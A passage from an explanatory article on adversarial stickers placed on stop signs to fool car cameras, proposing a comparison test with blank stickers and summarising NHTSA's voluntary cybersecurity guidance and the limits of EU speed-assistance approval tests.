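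A good first test would be to drive the production car that missed two of the altered stop signs past signs with blank stickers of the same shape. Ten runs would probably be enough to show a large difference between the blank stickers and the computed pattern. If the blank ones worked just as well, Gilmer and colleagues would be right that the computed pattern adds nothing, but the carmaker would have a more urgent problem, because its cars would be missing signs that people had defaced without trying to fool a camera.

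### Real attacks and the regulators' view

There seems to be no well-documented case of anyone maliciously using a computed sign pattern on a public road. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the stickers can pass for graffiti, and a driver whose car fails to display a stop sign will usually stop and forget about it.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, treats altered signs as a security risk in *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022). It advises carmakers to consider "road sign modification" along with false GPS signals, blinded cameras, jammed radar and inputs that make a network detect things that aren't there. As evidence, it cites demonstrations by security researchers, including work by McAfee on driver-assistance cameras and by Tencent's Keen Security Lab on Tesla's Autopilot, but no criminal use.

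NHTSA gives no estimate of how likely or how serious such an attack would be. It tells carmakers to assess the risks themselves, putting the safety of people in the car and on the road first, and refers them to the industry standard ISO/SAE 21434 for a method. Its phrase "road sign modification" sensibly covers both a strip of tape and a computed pattern, because a car has to cope with both.

The guidance is voluntary. The European Union's rules on speed assistance are binding, but their approval tests leave out badly damaged signs. A carmaker can therefore follow both without testing its cars on signs with stickers.
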